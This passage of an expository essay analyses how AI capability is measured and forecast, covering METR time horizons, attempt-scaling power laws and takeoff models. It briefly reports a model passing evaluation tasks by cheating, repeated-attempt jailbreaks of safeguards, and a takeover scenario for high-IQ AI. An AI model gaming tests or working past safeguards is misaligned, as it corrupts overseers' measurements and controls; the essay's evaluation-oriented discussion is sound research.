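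Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so one can be 61 times as long as another. But adding them together isn't meaningful. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A thousand systems with one-hour horizons don't make one system with a 1,000-hour horizon. So the best systems' share of total horizon has no clear meaning, unlike a share of wealth.

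### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The table compares their positions on Epoch's index with the time horizons that METR (2026) published in January.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150.0 | 24.2 | Not meaningful |
| 50% time horizon, in minutes | 3.5 | 214 | 210.5 | 61 |
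| Base-2 logarithm of the horizon | 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 | Not meaningful |

GPT-5's 19% lead on the index depends on where Epoch set the zero, so it is better to compare the difference in points with the number of doublings of the horizon. GPT-5 is 24.2 points and 5.9 doublings ahead, or about four points per doubling. If that rate held for other systems, about four points on the index would correspond to each doubling of the horizon and the two measures would contain much the same information, but one pair of systems isn't enough to show whether it does.

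The 61-fold ratio is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. METR had earlier used a set of 170 tasks to estimate 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 138 for GPT-5, a ratio of 26. Between the two estimates, METR added, removed and corrected tasks, but the systems stayed the same.

The logistic curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used METR's data on 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with length. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily at other lengths. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

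About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in this flat stretch, so the ratio of 61 exaggerates how much harder a task GPT-5 can do. Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. If difficulty also levelled off for very long tasks, horizons could become enormous without much change in ability.

### From reliability per step to length

A simple model shows how a bounded reliability becomes an unbounded length. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the system gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is p^n. Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

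n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success rate per step | 50% horizon, in steps | 80% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When the success rate per step, p, is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/(1 − p). This is proportional to attempts per failure, so the rule for changing units applies. If systems' success rates per step were spread evenly up to 100%, their horizons would have a tail index of 1. But if an outside fault, such as a network error, ruined one step in 10,000 for every system, no horizon could exceed about 6,931 steps.

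In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues use this formula to argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. They tested this by giving language models both the plan and the knowledge needed for a long, simple task, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. Larger models got further, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided it.

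The steps are not always independent. The formula overstates the horizon when one mistake makes later ones more likely, and it understates the horizon of a system that can notice and repair its errors. For example, a system that gets 99% of steps right but repairs nine out of ten mistakes effectively gets 99.9% right, so its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, so its success rate halves each time the task's length increases by the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord found that the model fit METR's original data well, and suggested that longer tasks are harder because they contain more subtasks at which an agent can fail. He left open whether the model would hold for other sets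 of tasks.

The model behind time horizons can't be right about each task separately, because tasks of the same length evidently differ a great deal in difficulty. If all two-hour tasks were equally difficult for a system with a two-hour horizon, it would succeed in about half its runs on each of them, and it would succeed in all of six runs on only about one task in 64. But METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's estimated horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

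A constant failure rate could still describe each task if the rate differed between tasks. Let the failure rate per minute vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging over the tasks gives a success rate of

h/(h + t)

for length t. This is exactly METR's logistic curve with a horizon of h and a β of ln 2, or about 0.69. The next table compares it with a single failure rate for all tasks.

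| Task length | Success with one failure rate for all tasks | Success with varying failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 80% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 times the horizon | About 1 in 10^30 | 1% |

The two columns are hard to tell apart below the horizon but differ greatly far above it. With a single rate, the chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. With varying rates, it falls as a power law, because a few long tasks are easy for the system and account for nearly all its successes on long tasks.

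### Repeated attempts and the hardest problems

The same kind of averaging explains how average success rates rise with repeated attempts. When a program can check answers, as it can for many coding and maths problems, a model can try each problem many times and succeed if any attempt is correct. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts. When failures are rare, this quantity roughly equals the share of problems still unsolved. Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in repeated attempts to get past the safeguards of AI systems.

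Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noticed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that these results seem to conflict with basic probability. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. They found that the failure rate did fall exponentially on each of 128 maths problems and 159 harmful prompts, but that the average over all of them followed a power law.

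The explanation is that problems differ in p. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success rates across the problems. The share still unsolved after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if f(p) is approximately C·p^(b − 1) for small p, where C and b are positive constants, then for large k the negative logarithm of the average success rate is approximately

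C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so the power law appears exactly when the density of success rates is a power law near zero.

This is because after k attempts, the model has solved almost every problem with a success rate well above 1/k. Most of the unsolved problems have success rates below roughly 1/k, and problems with rates that low make up a fraction of the whole proportional to k^(−b). For example, if success rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected unsolved fraction is 1/(k + 1), which is a tenth after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99.

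If no problem has a success rate below some positive minimum, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially with more attempts. This explains an exception in Hughes and colleagues' results, where failures to get past the safeguards of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the fall in the average failure rate.

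The result is easy to restate as a claim about a heavy tail. Let T be the number of attempts that a randomly chosen problem needs. T exceeds k exactly when the first k attempts fail, so

P(T > k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

The number of attempts needed, T, therefore has a power-law tail with index b across problems, although p itself is bounded. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) point out that the mean of T is infinite if b is below 1, which they call the more common case. They measured an index of 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted Brown and colleagues' curves with an index of about 0.35.

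With an index this low, the last problems take an extremely large number of attempts to solve. Suppose a fifth of the problems remain unsolved after ten attempts each. With an index of 0.34, 9% remain after 100 attempts and 4% after 1,000. With an index of 1, the figures would be 2% and 0.2%. If all the problems were equally hard, about one in ten million would remain after 100 attempts.

Because of the tail, someone who keeps trying each problem until the model solves it before moving on to the next will eventually get stuck on a very hard one. Meir and colleagues show that the number of problems solved this way grows as the number of attempts raised to the power b. When b is 0.34, ten times as many attempts solve only 2.2 times as many problems. They recommend trying every unsolved problem once before trying any of them again. On 300 real software issues, this solved the same number with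 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. It saves no attempts if every problem has to be solved, because each one still needs the same number.

### How strong is the evidence for this tail?

The fitted curve has an infinite mean, but the average number of attempts needed across the 164 problems is finite if the model has some chance of solving each one. The hardest problem may still determine that average. One problem with a success rate of one in a million would raise it by about 6,100 attempts. If even one problem is impossible for the model, the average is infinite whatever the shape of the tail.

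These cases are hard to tell apart. Meir and colleagues made 100 attempts at each problem, so a problem with a success rate of one in 10,000 would usually show no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a distribution to all the success rates, including the number of problems with no recorded success. On artificial data with a known index, their method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms. It still relies on the shape of the fitted distribution for success rates too small to observe.

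Levi offers a rival explanation in which problems needn't differ in difficulty. If attempts are correlated, each new one adds less than the one before. Suppose the i-th attempt is worth 1/i of an independent one. Then k attempts are worth about ln k independent ones. If a single attempt fails with probability q, all k fail with a probability of roughly q^(ln k), which equals k^(ln q). This is also a power law in k. Levi found that a version of this model fitted the curves well too.

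Differences between problems are the better explanation for the experiments described here. Each attempt started afresh from the same prompt, so attempts at a given problem were independent by design, and Schaeffer and colleagues saw the expected exponential decline. Correlation between attempts is more plausible when a model can read its earlier attempts, or when one person tries many similar ideas.

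The tail also depends on the system's ability relative to the difficulty of the problems. Meir and colleagues didn't report an index for the two larger models they tried on HumanEval, because those models solved almost everything within a few rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers may create the pattern by choosing problems that vary widely in difficulty, and that researchers may be more likely to publish results that show a power law.

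This distribution is across problems for one fixed AI system, as in Kwa's model of problem-solving, so its tail is not evidence that a few AI systems are vastly more capable than the rest.

### Growth over time and spread across systems

The systems METR has measured are the obvious set for studying how capability varies across systems. Their time horizons run from seconds to many hours. Most of that range comes from progress over time, which doesn't by itself produce a heavy tail.

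Suppose companies release AI systems at regular intervals, and the newest system's time horizon doubles at a steady rate, ten times in all, from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes. A tenth of the systems then fall within each doubling, so horizons are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The newest tenth of systems account for about half of the sum of all horizons, but no horizon exceeds 1,024 minutes.

In a Pareto distribution with an index of 1, by contrast, each doubling contains half as many systems as the one before. A sample ten times as large from that distribution would typically contain a record about ten times as high, whereas testing ten times as many systems from the same ten doublings would leave the record at about 1,024 minutes, and only later systems could raise it.

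Faster growth can change this. Suppose a system's horizon is proportional to 1/(T − t)^(1/α), where t is its release date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The horizon exceeds a value h only if the system was released within a certain period before T, and the length of that period is proportional to h^(−α). Evenly spaced releases therefore produce a Pareto tail with index α. If α is 1 and the horizon is one hour ten months before T, it is 10 hours one month before T and 100 hours about three days before T.

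METR tested a curve of this kind, called hyperbolic, on systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, and found that exponential growth fitted much better. But growth does seem to have sped up. In the January 2026 estimates, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. A single change to a faster exponential would explain these figures as well as a hyperbolic curve would. Part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks, because the earlier set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, rather than 89.

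Comparing systems released at about the same time removes most of the effect of growth. The time horizons METR published for leading models in July and August 2025 were 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, 114 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 138 for OpenAI's GPT-5, on the set of tasks it used then. The largest is 1.3 times the smallest, whereas GPT-5's horizon is 26 times GPT-4's on the same tasks.

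These three aren't a random sample. METR mainly tests notable releases, and when it changed its tasks it left out some models because they were far from the best of their time. Including every small or outdated model in use would widen the spread, mostly at the low end. We would also have to decide whether to count each model once or in proportion to how many people use it.

There are too few systems in any case. The January table has new estimates for 14 models, and Nguyen and Fithian's analysis covers 26, while Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 cases in the tail alone. The systems also aren't independent, so they give less information about a tail than the same number of unrelated systems would. Many are successive versions from the same few companies, which use similar methods and often similar data.

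One system's horizon can also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. This spread is across tasks, so it is again little evidence of how systems differ from one another.

### Where the measurements run out

A heavy tail would appear among the most capable systems, whose time horizons are the least reliable. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. If a system solves most of the longest tasks, the tasks set almost no upper limit on its estimated horizon, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

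METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Errors this large could make the distribution of measured horizons look heavy-tailed. The interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.66 in the natural logarithm of the horizon. If many systems all had a true horizon of 12 hours, and the errors in the logarithm were normal with that standard deviation, the measured horizons would be lognormal and one in a thousand would exceed about 90 hours.

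Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes passed tasks by cheating instead of completing them as intended. Its estimated horizon depends on how one treats those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
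| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. The interval is widest when METR discards the runs that involved cheating, because that leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

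The same difficulty arises in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which estimates the model's time horizon on tasks it does without first writing out its reasoning. The central estimate is 7.2 hours, but the interval runs from 13 minutes to infinity. The post also estimates the time horizon with additional, hypothetical benchmarks, and in several of those cases the central estimate falls to between 25 minutes and 1.6 hours.

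METR has since tried to extend its range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

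Time horizons are hard to measure for work such as writing research proposals. They require tasks that people can finish in a known time and a clear rule for success, but reviewers may disagree about whether a proposal is good. Leaving these tasks out keeps the measurement simple, but the resulting horizon then describes only work that is easy to score.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes a large difference. Using OpenAI's data on its own internal work, he finds that the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. But employees may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold success rates down even as ability rises. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving every new model the same sample of real tasks.

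## How the choice of measure changes an AI forecast

Forecasters extrapolate a measure of AI capability, such as time horizon, and then use it to predict consequences, such as faster research. The measure's unit and the shape of its tail affect both steps, so forecasters who agree on the data can still disagree about whether progress will be gradual or explosive.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose a company makes n independent attempts at a problem and uses only the best result. The best result is typically close to the value that each attempt has a 1 in n chance of exceeding, since at least one attempt exceeds it about 63% of the time. For a Pareto distribution with a smallest value of 1 and tail exponent α, the typical best is n^(1/α). For an exponential distribution it is proportional to ln n, and for a normal distribution it grows about as fast as the square root of ln n.

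| Distribution of results | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 | Best of 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Lognormal, median 1, standard deviation of the natural logarithm 1 | 22 | 116 | 403 |
| Pareto, smallest value 1, tail index 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

Extra attempts therefore raise the best result far more when the tail is heavy.

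A company can make large numbers of attempts cheaply by running many copies of one AI system. The copies all have the same ability, so only the variation across attempts matters here. The tail of that variation also determines whether it is better to pay for more copies or for a better system. Under the Pareto distribution, doubling the quality of every attempt is worth as much as making four times as many attempts. Starting from a thousand attempts, doubling quality is worth as much as making 13 times as many attempts under the lognormal distribution and a thousand times as many under the exponential.

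All of this assumes that only the best result counts. If the value of each attempt adds to the total, as when copies of an AI fix bugs in different programs, a thousand times as many attempts produce about a thousand times the total value, whatever the distribution, as long as its mean is finite.

Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half the variance in the logarithm of a lognormal result comes from something all the copies share, such as a misconception about the problem. Going from a thousand copies to a million then multiplies the best result by 3.2 instead of 5.3.

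Someone also has to find out which result is best, and in research that usually takes an experiment. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought the time experiments take would limit progress even if AI labour were abundant. They guessed the overall pace might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were.

If a company's AI systems produce a million ideas and it can test only a thousand, the best idea it tests typically has a value of 22 under the lognormal distribution if it chooses at random, and 116 if it chooses perfectly. Under the Pareto distribution, the figures are 32 and 1,000. Skill at choosing ideas is therefore more valuable when the distribution has a heavier tail.

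### When the tail is uncertain

Forecasters rarely know which row of the table applies. The advice from Daniel and Todd to move only part of the way towards the heavy-tailed view follows from a simple formula. For someone with credence p (a degree of belief) in a heavy tail and 1 − p in a thin one, the expected distribution is a mixture:

P(X > x) = p·P_heavy(X > x) + (1 − p)·P_thin(X > x).

The mixture is heavy-tailed however small p is, because the first term eventually becomes much larger than the second. But if p is small enough, the mixture stays close to the thin-tailed distribution at a given quantile, such as the top 1%.

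The next table applies this to the best of n attempts. The forecaster assigns 90% credence to an exponential distribution and 10% to a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, each with a median of 100. All the attempts come from the same distribution, so we average the two typical maximums.

| Attempts | Best if exponential | Best if Pareto | Average, weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 664 | 707 | 669 |
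| 1,000 | 997 | 2,240 | 1,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,990 | 70,700 | 8,870 |

A forecaster can ignore the possibility of a heavy tail when there are 100 attempts, but with a million attempts, assigning it a 10% probability more than quadruples the expected result.

The average of 8,870 can mislead because it is far from what either distribution predicts. The most likely best result is about 1,990, with a 10% chance of about 70,700. An investor making many such bets may reasonably use the average, but someone planning for a dangerous outcome needs to consider the two cases separately.

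The argument also gives an infinite expected value if the forecaster treats the tail as unlimited and assigns even a tiny probability to a tail index of 1 or less. A hypothesis the forecaster thinks very unlikely can therefore determine the result. To get a usable answer, the forecaster has to set a largest possible value, and the answer may depend heavily on that choice.

### Intelligence as the logarithm of compute

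An online essay from 2026 argues that forecasters should measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale, and that superintelligence then looks much further away. The argument uses effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It has four steps:

1. The best AI systems' success rate on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% along a logistic curve, in about a year.
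2. Effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, so the same curve is also logistic in the logarithm of effective compute. Most benchmarks take between half a factor of ten and two factors of ten.
3. In item response theory, people's chance of answering an IQ question correctly also follows a logistic curve. It takes about 50 IQ points to rise from 10% to 90% on a typical question.
4. If the two curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points.

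The author calls this a rough estimate and considers 25 to 100 points plausible. The author chose a logarithmic axis for simplicity. The curves are symmetric and have similar widths on that axis, whereas on an ordinary axis they would be lopsided, and later benchmarks would have far wider curves than earlier ones.

At this rate, going from an IQ of 100 to an IQ of 1,000 takes 18 factors of ten. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, too far to be a rank in a population, so the argument depends on extending the item response scale. Tenfold growth a year would take about two decades, and the author doubts that it could last that long. Better processors might supply five factors before reaching the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release in ordinary computing. Better algorithms might supply another five. The remaining eight would have to come from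 more hardware and energy, although data centres already use about 1% of the world's electricity. The author guesses that AI will reach an IQ of 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, provided that companies can find or generate enough training data.

The exchange rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Reaching an IQ of 1,000 would take 36 factors of ten at 25 points each, but nine at 100 points each. One project that gives AI systems unpublished IQ questions recorded scores rising from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year, which is below the author's whole range. The author treats this rate as a lower bound because AI systems are much better at some kinds of question than at others, which spreads their progress on a mixed test over a longer period. This may be right, but no direct measurement supports the figure of 50.

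A reader also objected that small models trained to imitate larger ones have less than half as many parameters but don't seem 30 or more points less intelligent. The author replied that this kind of training breaks the usual link between a model's size and the compute used to produce it.

### Does the logarithm show diminishing returns?

Another reader argued that the curves reflect how people design benchmarks. Nobody releases a benchmark that the best systems have already solved, and designers choose questions hard enough to last for a while. The curves would therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving.

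This may explain why the logarithmic axis gives the simplest picture, though the author answered that it doesn't. If designers aim for benchmarks that last about a year, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, most benchmarks will span about a tenfold range of effective compute, whatever the relationship between compute and intelligence. Curves for single questions would be better evidence, because no designer has mixed easy and hard items to stretch them. The author proposes this test, using questions that AI systems haven't seen in training and for which researchers have also measured people's curves.

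Even if the curves are exactly as the author describes, the diminishing returns come from measuring in IQ points. Going from a 10% to a 90% success rate multiplies the odds of success by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. If this takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, the odds grow almost with the square of compute, so the same curves show increasing returns when we measure in odds.

The effects of intelligence could also scale differently. A third reader suggested that within the human range, the returns to an extra point vary by task from less than proportional to exponential. For some tasks, ability below a certain level is worth nothing. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in effective compute would be worth if it added 50 points and a fixed number of points doubled the value of a system's work.

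| IQ points that double the value | Gain in value from tenfold compute | Value grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2 times | The square root of compute |
| 15 | 10 times | Compute |
| 10 | 32 times | Compute to the power of 1.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 times | The cube of compute |

If an AI's score rises by 50 IQ points each time compute grows tenfold, and every 15 points (one standard deviation) double the value of its work, then value grows in proportion to compute. If a smaller gain is enough to double the value, returns to compute increase. Value that doubles with each fixed gain in IQ would also give people's output a heavy tail. If every 10 points double the value of a person's work, the top 1% of people produce about 10% of the total.

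Nobody has measured these returns over a wide range of work. The author replied that the chance of success at a single task follows a logistic curve, so it levels off, and that the total return depends on how many valuable tasks exist at each level of difficulty. The first systems to reach a new level might find many easy gains that were previously out of reach, with smaller gains later. On this account, which is reasonable, the value of an extra point is an open empirical question that we can't settle using the logarithmic scale.

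The author also doesn't infer that superintelligence would be safe. On this scale, a lead of 100 points multiplies the odds of success on any task by 81², or 6,561. If a person has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a system 100 points ahead has a 98.5% chance. The author thinks a system with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that at current rates AI gains 100 points in about two years.

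Taking the logarithm of a measure also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. It turns exponential growth into a straight line, but if a curve reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does so on the same date. The author's argument against such a curve is instead that the Solar System has limited energy and matter.

Another writer recommends measuring intelligence by training compute itself instead, at least for systems with the same architecture, just as we measure wealth in dollars. By this measure, a system trained with ten times the compute is ten times as intelligent. Both units rank the systems in the same order, and benchmark scores are consistent with either.

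### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have popularised a chart of intelligence on which a village idiot and Einstein are almost next to each other, with a chimpanzee well below them. If the chart is right, AI will go from the level of the least able people to far beyond the most able in very little time. There would then be only a short period in which AI could transform the economy but could not yet threaten humanity.

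Critics reply that in chess and Go, AI took years or decades to go from matching weak human players to beating the best. They expect driving to follow the same pattern, though image generation seems to have moved faster. The program AlphaZero learned to beat the best players within hours by playing against itself, but the critics don't count this as a rapid crossing of the human range, because programs had first matched weak players decades earlier.

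Calendar time is a good unit for a forecast because it doesn't depend on how we score ability, but the time to cross the human range depends on both the range's width and the speed of progress. At the 2026 essay's estimate of 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the range from three standard deviations below average to three above, or IQ 55 to 145, covers 1.8 factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI crosses that range in 1.8 years. If it only doubles every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law, the crossing takes 12 years. A slow crossing in chess therefore doesn't rule out a fast one today.

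The human range of 1.8 factors of ten can look wide or narrow. The essay describes it as surprisingly wide, since a 63-fold difference is far larger than the differences in people's height or weight. But on a logarithmic scale, it is only a tenth of the distance from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000. On a linear scale of compute, where IQ 1,000 is 10^18 times as high as IQ 100, the entire human range would be an invisible dot near zero, much as on Yudkowsky and Bostrom's chart.

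Each side also tends to choose examples that suit its view. People who think the range is narrow cite abilities with natural units and plenty of room above the human level. For example, most people can repeat four or five digits backwards, and few fall outside that range by more than about one digit, while a computer can store trillions. People who think the range is wide cite achievements such as discovering general relativity, which the median person has no realistic chance of matching. One critic called this circular, because if we choose tasks that only the best people can do, the best will look immeasurably better than the median however narrow the range is.

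Training also complicates the comparison. A thousand years ago the median person couldn't read or do arithmetic, mainly for lack of schooling. The gap between a chess champion and a casual player reflects thousands of hours of practice as well as talent, so it may be a poor measure of differences in general intelligence. The gap still matters for forecasting when AI will outperform experts in a particular job, because employers compare the system with trained people.

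The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides forecast the same interval, such as the time between AI matching the median software engineer and matching the best one. The result would apply to only one occupation at one rate of progress, but it wouldn't depend on how either side measures intelligence.

### Research taste in a forecasting model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes a forecast that depends directly on how much ability varies among people. It divides progress into three stages, in which AI first automates the coding at an AI company, then matches the company's best researcher, and finally improves itself to superintelligence. The last two stages depend mainly on research taste, which is the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

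The model treats taste as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. Among human researchers, taste is lognormally distributed, with a median of 1 and a value of 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile. The standard deviation of its natural logarithm is therefore 0.42, and the top 1% of researchers have only 2.9% of total taste. The distribution is strictly heavy-tailed, but only very mildly, and its spread is similar to that of Sinatra and colleagues' Q among physicists.

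The mild tail has a large effect because the modellers extend it to AI. They assume that an AI's taste, measured in standard deviations above the median researcher, rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. They then convert standard deviations into taste with the formula for humans, in which each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have 45 times the median taste. If each standard deviation instead added a fixed amount, with the median researcher still at 1 and the top researcher still at 3.7, the AI's taste would be only 8.9.

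It is hard to choose between these two formulas using evidence about human researchers, because at the 90th percentile the first gives a taste of 1.7 and the second 2.1. The modellers' survey answers from 12 people roughly support the multiplying version, but so few opinions about the human range are weak evidence for a formula that has to work far outside it. The model includes limits that eventually slow the growth of taste.

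Taste also determines whether the model produces an intelligence explosion without more computing power or better coding. Let S be the efficiency of AI software. Ideas get harder to find as S rises, at a rate set by a parameter β. Each doubling of effective compute produces m doublings of taste. If everything else stays fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to

S^(m − β).

If m is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last, which the modellers call a taste-only singularity. With m − β = 0.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took three months, S would reach infinity after about 23 months if nothing else limited it. Each doubling would instead take 15% longer than the last if m − β were −0.2.

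The spread of human taste affects the forecast through m. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median taste. If β is 0.5, a singularity then requires AI to gain more than 0.82 standard deviations of taste with each doubling of effective compute. If that researcher had ten times the median taste, the threshold would fall to 0.47. Lifland's parameters give a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity. His median simulation takes five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence, but he expects about two years after allowing for factors outside the model.

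The threshold for superintelligence also depends on the unit. The modellers require the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If we apply this to taste and take the best human taste to be 3.7 times the median, the threshold is 9.1 times the median when we measure the gaps in multiples of median taste, and about 51 times the median when we measure them in standard deviations.

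The modellers also had to choose how to combine the taste of everyone at a company. The model uses the average, so AI starts to help as soon as it can replace the worst researchers. But a company's best researchers often set its direction. If only the best researcher's taste counted, AI taste would contribute nothing until it passed 3.7. The modellers accept that a different rule might be better but say they ran out of time to change it.

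One critic doubts that taste is a general capacity. On this view, researchers acquire taste from experience with experiments, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. More effective compute would then improve taste only as fast as new experiments provided that experience.

Existing tests don't measure taste in the unit the model uses. In one test, AI systems judge research proposals, a task on which human experts are right 77% of the time. Another uses a ranking of papers by how quickly they gather citations. Neither a percentage nor a ranking shows whether the best idea is worth twice as much as the median idea or a hundred times as much. To find out, researchers could carry out all the proposals in a sample and measure how much each improves an AI system.

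### What the forecast looks like without taste

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, suggests that forecasting when AI research will be automated doesn't require modelling taste separately. Kwa reduced the AI Futures model's 33 parameters to eight and didn't model taste separately, but his median simulation still has AI automating more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

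The main variable is f, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. It is a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute, so it approaches 100% but never reaches it. People do the remaining tasks. If AI's share takes almost no time, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as before. As with attempts per failure, automating 90% of tasks multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

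Kwa then assumes strongly diminishing returns to labour, because research also needs computing power. If the speed of research grows with labour to the power of 0.2, which is within his range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast. Progress would level off on a chart of f and rise ever more steeply on a chart of 1/(1 − f). The effect on the speed of research lies between the two.

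Kwa's model can therefore forecast the date of automation without a separate assumption about superhuman taste. The date depends more on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra compute it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa cautions that he based the parameters on educated guesses and wrote the model in about 15 hours. He also says it can't predict how fast AI would improve after automation, when superhuman taste might make research far more efficient.

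In the AI Futures model, the predicted date of automated coding depends heavily on how time horizons grow. Kwa found that changing one parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move that date from 2028 to 2049. Three months after releasing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasters had shortened their timelines and that Kokotajlo now expected automated coding sooner. The later stages, which are driven by research taste, remain as uncertain as before because nobody can yet observe research taste above the human level.

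### Selecting with a flawed score

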